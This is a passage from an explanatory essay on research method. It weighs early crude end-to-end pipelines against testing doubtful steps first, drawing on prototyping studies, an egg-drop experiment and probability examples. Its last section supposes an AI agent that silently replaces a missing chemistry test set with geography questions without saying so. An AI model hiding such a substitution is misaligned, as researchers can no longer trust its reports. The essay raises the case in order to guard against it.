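The last row comes from Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1975 that anyone building a new kind of system should "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow" (reproduced in inkdroid's *Plan One To Throw Away*). He argued that even the best planning doesn't get such a system right the first time. Twenty years later he withdrew the advice because it assumed that a team builds software in one fixed sequence, from design to finished product (quoted in safnet's 2011 blog post *Mythical Man-Month*). By then he preferred to grow a system in increments.

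Brooks still expected first designs to be wrong, but he gave up the idea of building a complete system and then starting again. A researcher can follow his later view by keeping the connections between the pipeline's steps and the checks on their output, while replacing the stand-ins with better versions.

In research, a pipeline that connects but fakes the central step tests very little, because the researcher may not know whether that step is possible at all. This differs from most software projects, where the team can usually assume that each component will work and mainly needs to know whether the components connect.

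People now write these practices into instructions for AI agents. An instruction file on skills.cat calls Karpathy's recipe "still canonical" and makes getting the end-to-end version running the second step, after studying the data. LLM-Coding's *Walking Skeleton*, an entry in a catalogue of terms for prompting coding models, says integration risks will surface "on day one instead of week twelve". These pages are evidence that practitioners believe the advice, but neither measures its effect.

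### Which to do first

A researcher may not have time in the first week both to test the most doubtful step and to build the whole pipeline. They can decide which to do first by treating the crude run as one more check and applying the ordering rule from the previous section, which ranks checks by their chance of ending the project per week of work.

With the invented numbers above, the crude run has an 18% chance of exposing a fatal hidden fault and takes two weeks, which is 9% per week. Suppose the test with fifty handwritten statements has a 20% chance of ending the project and takes one working day, a rate of 100% per week. The test should then come first. If it took three weeks instead, its rate would fall to about 7% per week, and the crude pipeline should come first. The pipeline's advantage would actually be somewhat larger than these rates suggest, because a run through every step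 also tests some of the listed risks.

A researcher should therefore start with a doubtful step if testing it takes very little work, and otherwise build the pipeline. In the invented study, the researcher would spend a day on the handwritten statements first, then move on to the fifty real questions. The several thousand careful questions can wait until the classifier has beaten the ten-word rule.

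## How well the approach works and where it misleads

Researchers who recommend crude pipelines mostly base their advice on their own projects. No known experiment compares research projects with and without an early end-to-end run. The nearest controlled evidence comes from student software teams and from a design exercise with raw eggs.

### What researchers report

Steinhardt estimates that his method at least doubles productivity, but he bases this on his own career, and he changed other things at the same time. Chan describes two failures in more detail in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. In late 2016 and early 2017, he spent a month on tree-structured networks, which process a sentence as a branching structure. It seemed obvious to him that language should be tree-shaped. He spent most of the month cleaning up code instead of running new experiments,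 and the idea turned out to be wrong. He thinks he would have noticed much sooner if he had trained small models on small, made-up tasks where a tree structure ought to help.

In the other failed project, Chan wanted to use Bayesian neural networks' uncertainty estimates to choose which questions to ask when learning what people value. A toy problem with four dimensions could have exposed the failure early.

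Both cases are more direct evidence for testing a doubtful part early than for building a full crude pipeline. A crude version of the Bayesian project would probably have given poor results, but Chan would still have had to work out which part was at fault. He also chose both examples in hindsight, so they don't show how often an early test finds nothing or makes someone abandon a good idea.

In December 2024 Chan wrote that the advice had held up but that he would no longer actively recommend the post. By then, AI safety researchers had moved strongly towards experiments, and several other guides gave the same advice. This trend is weak evidence that the advice works, because experiments had also become easier. Chan notes that testing an idea against reality can now be as simple as pasting in a prompt.

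### Experiments with prototypes

In 1982 Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt had seven student teams at UCLA write the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software. Four teams had to write specifications first. The other three had to have a prototype running by the middle of the ten weeks. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
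|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Functionality (out of 10) | 6.08 | 4.78 |
| Robustness (out of 10) | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Ease of use (out of 10) | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Ease of learning (out of 10) | 3.71 | 4.89 |
| Earlier programming experience, in months | 36 | 53 |

The prototyping teams worked 44% fewer hours than the specifying teams, and their four quality scores add up to almost the same total. But they started with more experience. According to Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, the specifying teams also had to write two extra documents. The specifying teams had slightly more members too, and per member the gap in hours shrinks to about 34%. Most of the program was user interface, which people can judge more easily from a prototype than from a document.

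The prototyping teams saved time mainly by building less, since both groups wrote about six lines of code an hour. According to Kwan and Berry, specifying teams accepted a new feature because it was just another sentence in the specification, while prototyping teams would add it if they had time. A researcher who has built a rough version of every step may likewise be less tempted to promise an extra experiment.

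The specifying teams' programs were easier to put together than the prototyping teams', which counts against the advice because an early end-to-end run should catch faults between parts. Researchers can borrow from both methods by writing down what each step must pass to the next before they build anything. Two student teams at Aalborg University combined specifications and prototypes in this way in 1990, and their total scores averaged 28, against about 18 at UCLA. But the Aalborg teams had better tools and more time, and Mathiassen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as conclusive. Both teams found new risks as they worked, and neither calculated its risks in any detail.

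Surveys of companies also support building early versions. MacCormack and colleagues studied 29 products from 17 internet software firms and found that earlier market feedback was usually associated with higher quality. In a later survey of 29 projects, early prototypes were associated with higher productivity and fewer defects. Kwan and Berry caution that the firms supplied these data by questionnaire, and well-run firms may be better at prototyping and everything else.

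The egg experiment gives cleaner evidence. In 2009 Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, asked 28 students to protect a raw egg from a fall, using materials such as pipe cleaners, sticks and foam. Everyone had 25 minutes to design and 15 minutes to build a final version from fresh materials. The researchers encouraged one randomly chosen group to run test drops from the fifth minute on and stopped the other group from testing. Eggs survived falls averaging 6.1 feet in the group encouraged to test and 3.3 feet in the other group.

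A test drop is a small end-to-end run because it tries the whole design at once. The test drops also exposed problems the students hadn't foreseen. One student realized that her first design hit the ground much harder than she expected, and another realized that a vessel dropped from higher up doesn't fall straight. But the comparison group couldn't test at all, so the experiment supports testing in general more than testing early. The students who tested also got more practice at building.

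Dow and colleagues describe a student whose design kept breaking eggs when dropped from low heights, and who never worked out that its wooden frame was probably cracking them. They also observed that many students stuck with their first idea, even after mediocre tests. The class summary *Changing ways we do prototyping* reports that in a follow-up experiment on web advertisements, people who made several drafts before getting any feedback did better than people who revised one draft at a time. A researcher can guard against fixating on a first idea by sketching two or three approaches to the central step before running any of them.

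Berry and Wing (1984) suggest in *Specifying and Prototyping* that specifications and prototypes both help because the real implementation is then the second time someone has thought carefully through the problem. If so, a careful written plan might provide much of the benefit of a crude pipeline. One of Berry's students spent almost five months of a ten-month software project on requirements and still finished on time, but Berry, her customer, had already used prototypes by earlier students. A written research plan also can't reveal facts about the world, such as that the model's false answers were longer than its true ones.

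### Whether late problems cost more

An early run is worth the time it takes only if finding the same fault later would waste much more. Software engineers have long believed that delay makes errors far more expensive to fix, up to a hundred times more by some estimates. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to one 1981 book and related works, then examined records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014.

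In this study, errors found later did not consistently take longer to resolve. The median coding error took 10 minutes to resolve in code review and 13 in system testing. Errors in the requirements took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing, but that difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning errors, from 8 minutes in an early review to 24 in unit tests.

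This is a good reason not to treat every late bug as a disaster. But most of the projects were short, with a median length of about two months, and the data stop before delivery. All the teams also used a process with reviews at each stage, and they removed 44% of the errors before coding began. Those reviews may have caught the errors that would have become hard to fix later.

Fixing a fault late in a research project can also mean collecting data again, which most software fixes don't require. In the invented study, changing the instructions to the model takes a minute in any week, but after a late change several thousand answers have to be collected again. Some research faults can't be fixed at all. An early run is therefore most useful for catching faults that spoil data or end the project, and much less useful for catching ordinary bugs.

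### When a crude version fails because it is crude

A crude pipeline can produce a false negative, where a sound idea fails because its first version was poor. Steinhardt warns that one failed attempt may cover only 0.1% of an approach's possible implementations. In his example of three steps with ten options each, a single pipeline tries one of 1,000 combinations.

How much a failure should change the researcher's mind depends on how often a crude version of a sound idea works. Let p be the chance that the idea is sound and s the chance that a crude version of a sound idea succeeds. If an unsound idea always fails, the chance that the idea is sound after one failure is

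p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 50% and s is 60%, a failure lowers p to 29%. If s is only 2%, because 20 of the 1,000 combinations work, a failure lowers p only to 49.5%, so the researcher learns almost nothing.

Steinhardt's answer is to ask why after every failure. A reason that rules out one of the ten options for the first step, whatever is chosen for the other steps, removes 100 combinations, and a reason that rules out all ten ends the project. Steinhardt usually finds that the steps depend on one another and can't be solved separately, so he prefers to rule out whole approaches. When he feels pessimistic about an approach but fails to show that it can't work, he often becomes more optimistic about it.

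A rough version may fail because the problem is hard, even if the approach is valid. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is just difficult. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and a month's work on a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. After a failed month, the approach still has a 44% chance of being valid if the problem is hard, but only 9% if it is easy.

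When other approaches also fail, the problem is more likely to be hard, which makes the first approach look better again. Wu shows that the best strategy is therefore to alternate between new approaches and old ones, although a researcher who knew how hard the problem was would never go back. This is a good reason to keep the code and notes from a failed crude pipeline. Wu's model leaves out diagnosis. A researcher who knows why the first version failed can often choose between approaches without waiting for more failures.

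### When a crude version succeeds for the wrong reason

A crude version gives a false positive when it works but the full version won't. After a comment by Scott Emmons, Chan added a note to his post that toy results alone are not enough. Toy problems are often more informative when a method fails on them. An algorithm that can't handle four dimensions is unlikely to handle thousands, but one that can may still fail on thousands.

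Stand-ins can have the same effect if they hide the hard part. Suppose that in the invented study the researcher needs false answers quickly and asks the model about popular myths. The model repeats many of them, and the classifier flags them well. But the classifier may have learned to recognise myths, and would then miss the model's ordinary mistakes. The first run would look like a success, and the researcher might collect thousands of questions because of it.

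The remedy is to follow an early success with a slightly larger test. The researcher can replace the myths with ordinary questions, run everything again, and then try 500 questions before moving to several thousand. At the speed of the earlier example, 500 questions take less than two hours.

### Rough code and early tools

Rough code can also stay in use after it has served its purpose. *Estimating Software Prototypes* reports that among one software consultancy's clients, about 65% of prototypes were disposable and 25% were evolutionary, meaning that they grew into the product. The low robustness scores at UCLA suggest that such products can lack robustness. But Kwan and Berry report that most of the students there would rather have maintained the prototyped programs, even though they thought the specified ones were better designed.

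In research, the greater danger is a forgotten shortcut. For example, a line of code that keeps only the first 50 answers is sensible on the first day, but if it is still there during a run of 5,000, it discards the other 4,950. The researcher can make each shortcut print a warning beside the final result, so that anyone copying the chart into a paper will see the warning.

Researchers also have to decide when to replace rough code with proper tools, such as scripts that automate a repeated task. Steinhardt doesn't offer a rule, but he says building a tool early speeds up all the work that follows, while waiting gives researchers the experience to know what the tool should do.

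A script that takes 16 hours to write and saves half an hour per run saves time overall only after 32 runs. But before the first end-to-end run, the researcher doesn't know whether there will be that many, or whether the slow step will stay in the pipeline. Chan's month of cleaning up code for tree-structured networks is an example of polishing too early. A reasonable compromise is to do a task by hand until the pipeline has run a few times, then automate the step that takes the most time.

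### Projects with no cheap small version

Some projects have no informative small version. Wu gives the example of a computer scientist who wants an AI model with some new property and doesn't know at what scale it might appear. If a small model lacks the property, that is little evidence that a large one would lack it too.

Sometimes a finer measure solves this. In Miranda's arithmetic example, scoring whole answers makes a small run look like a failure, while scoring each digit shows that the model gets half the digits right. The researcher can then see whether the score rises with model size before paying for a large model.

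Where no such measure exists, more study beforehand is worthwhile. Kwan and Berry reproduce data on 25 NASA projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope. Projects that spent about 4% of their development cost on studying the problem overran their budgets by up to 165%, while those that spent 23% had overruns as low as 20%. This may be partly because longer study produces more realistic budgets, which are easier to keep to. Even when a project needs more study beforehand, a team can often run the analysis on simulated data before the real data exist.

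### What AI agents change

AI agents make crude pipelines less work to build, but they can't yet be relied on to build one alone. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Without help, the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of tasks that involve writing complex code for running finished models.

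If agents had a 46% chance of completing each of the five tasks in a crude pipeline, and the outcomes were independent, they would complete all five unaided only 2% of the time, so people would still have to step in.

When attempts take little effort, a researcher can make more of them, which reduces false negatives. If 2% of the combinations work, a researcher who tries one at random has a 2% chance of finding a working version, while one whose agents try 50 has a 64% chance. But more attempts produce more false positives. A classifier that guesses at random has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 chemistry answers right. Among 50 such classifiers, if their guesses are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. The researcher should therefore test the best of the 50 again on fresh questions.

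An agent that works around an obstacle without mentioning it causes a more awkward problem, because the run is meant to expose obstacles. Suppose the file of chemistry answers is missing, and the agent tests the classifier on leftover geography questions instead without saying so. The chart looks normal, but the study no longer tests whether the classifier works on an unfamiliar subject.

The break-even rule gives how likely a run must be to expose a hidden fault to be worth the time it takes. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of a hidden fault and 16 weeks at stake, an agent's half-week run needs more than about a 10% chance of exposing the fault. The two-week version written by hand needed about 42% and had 60%. So the agent's run can miss many more faults and still be worth doing, provided that the researcher doesn't take a clean result as proof that nothing is wrong.

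Simple checks that don't depend on the agent's account make such omissions easier to catch. A short script can count the questions, answers and recordings at every step and stop the run if the numbers don't match. In this example the totals might match, so the script should also count the questions in each subject. The researcher should still read a few of the test answers, and would see at once that they were about rivers and capitals.
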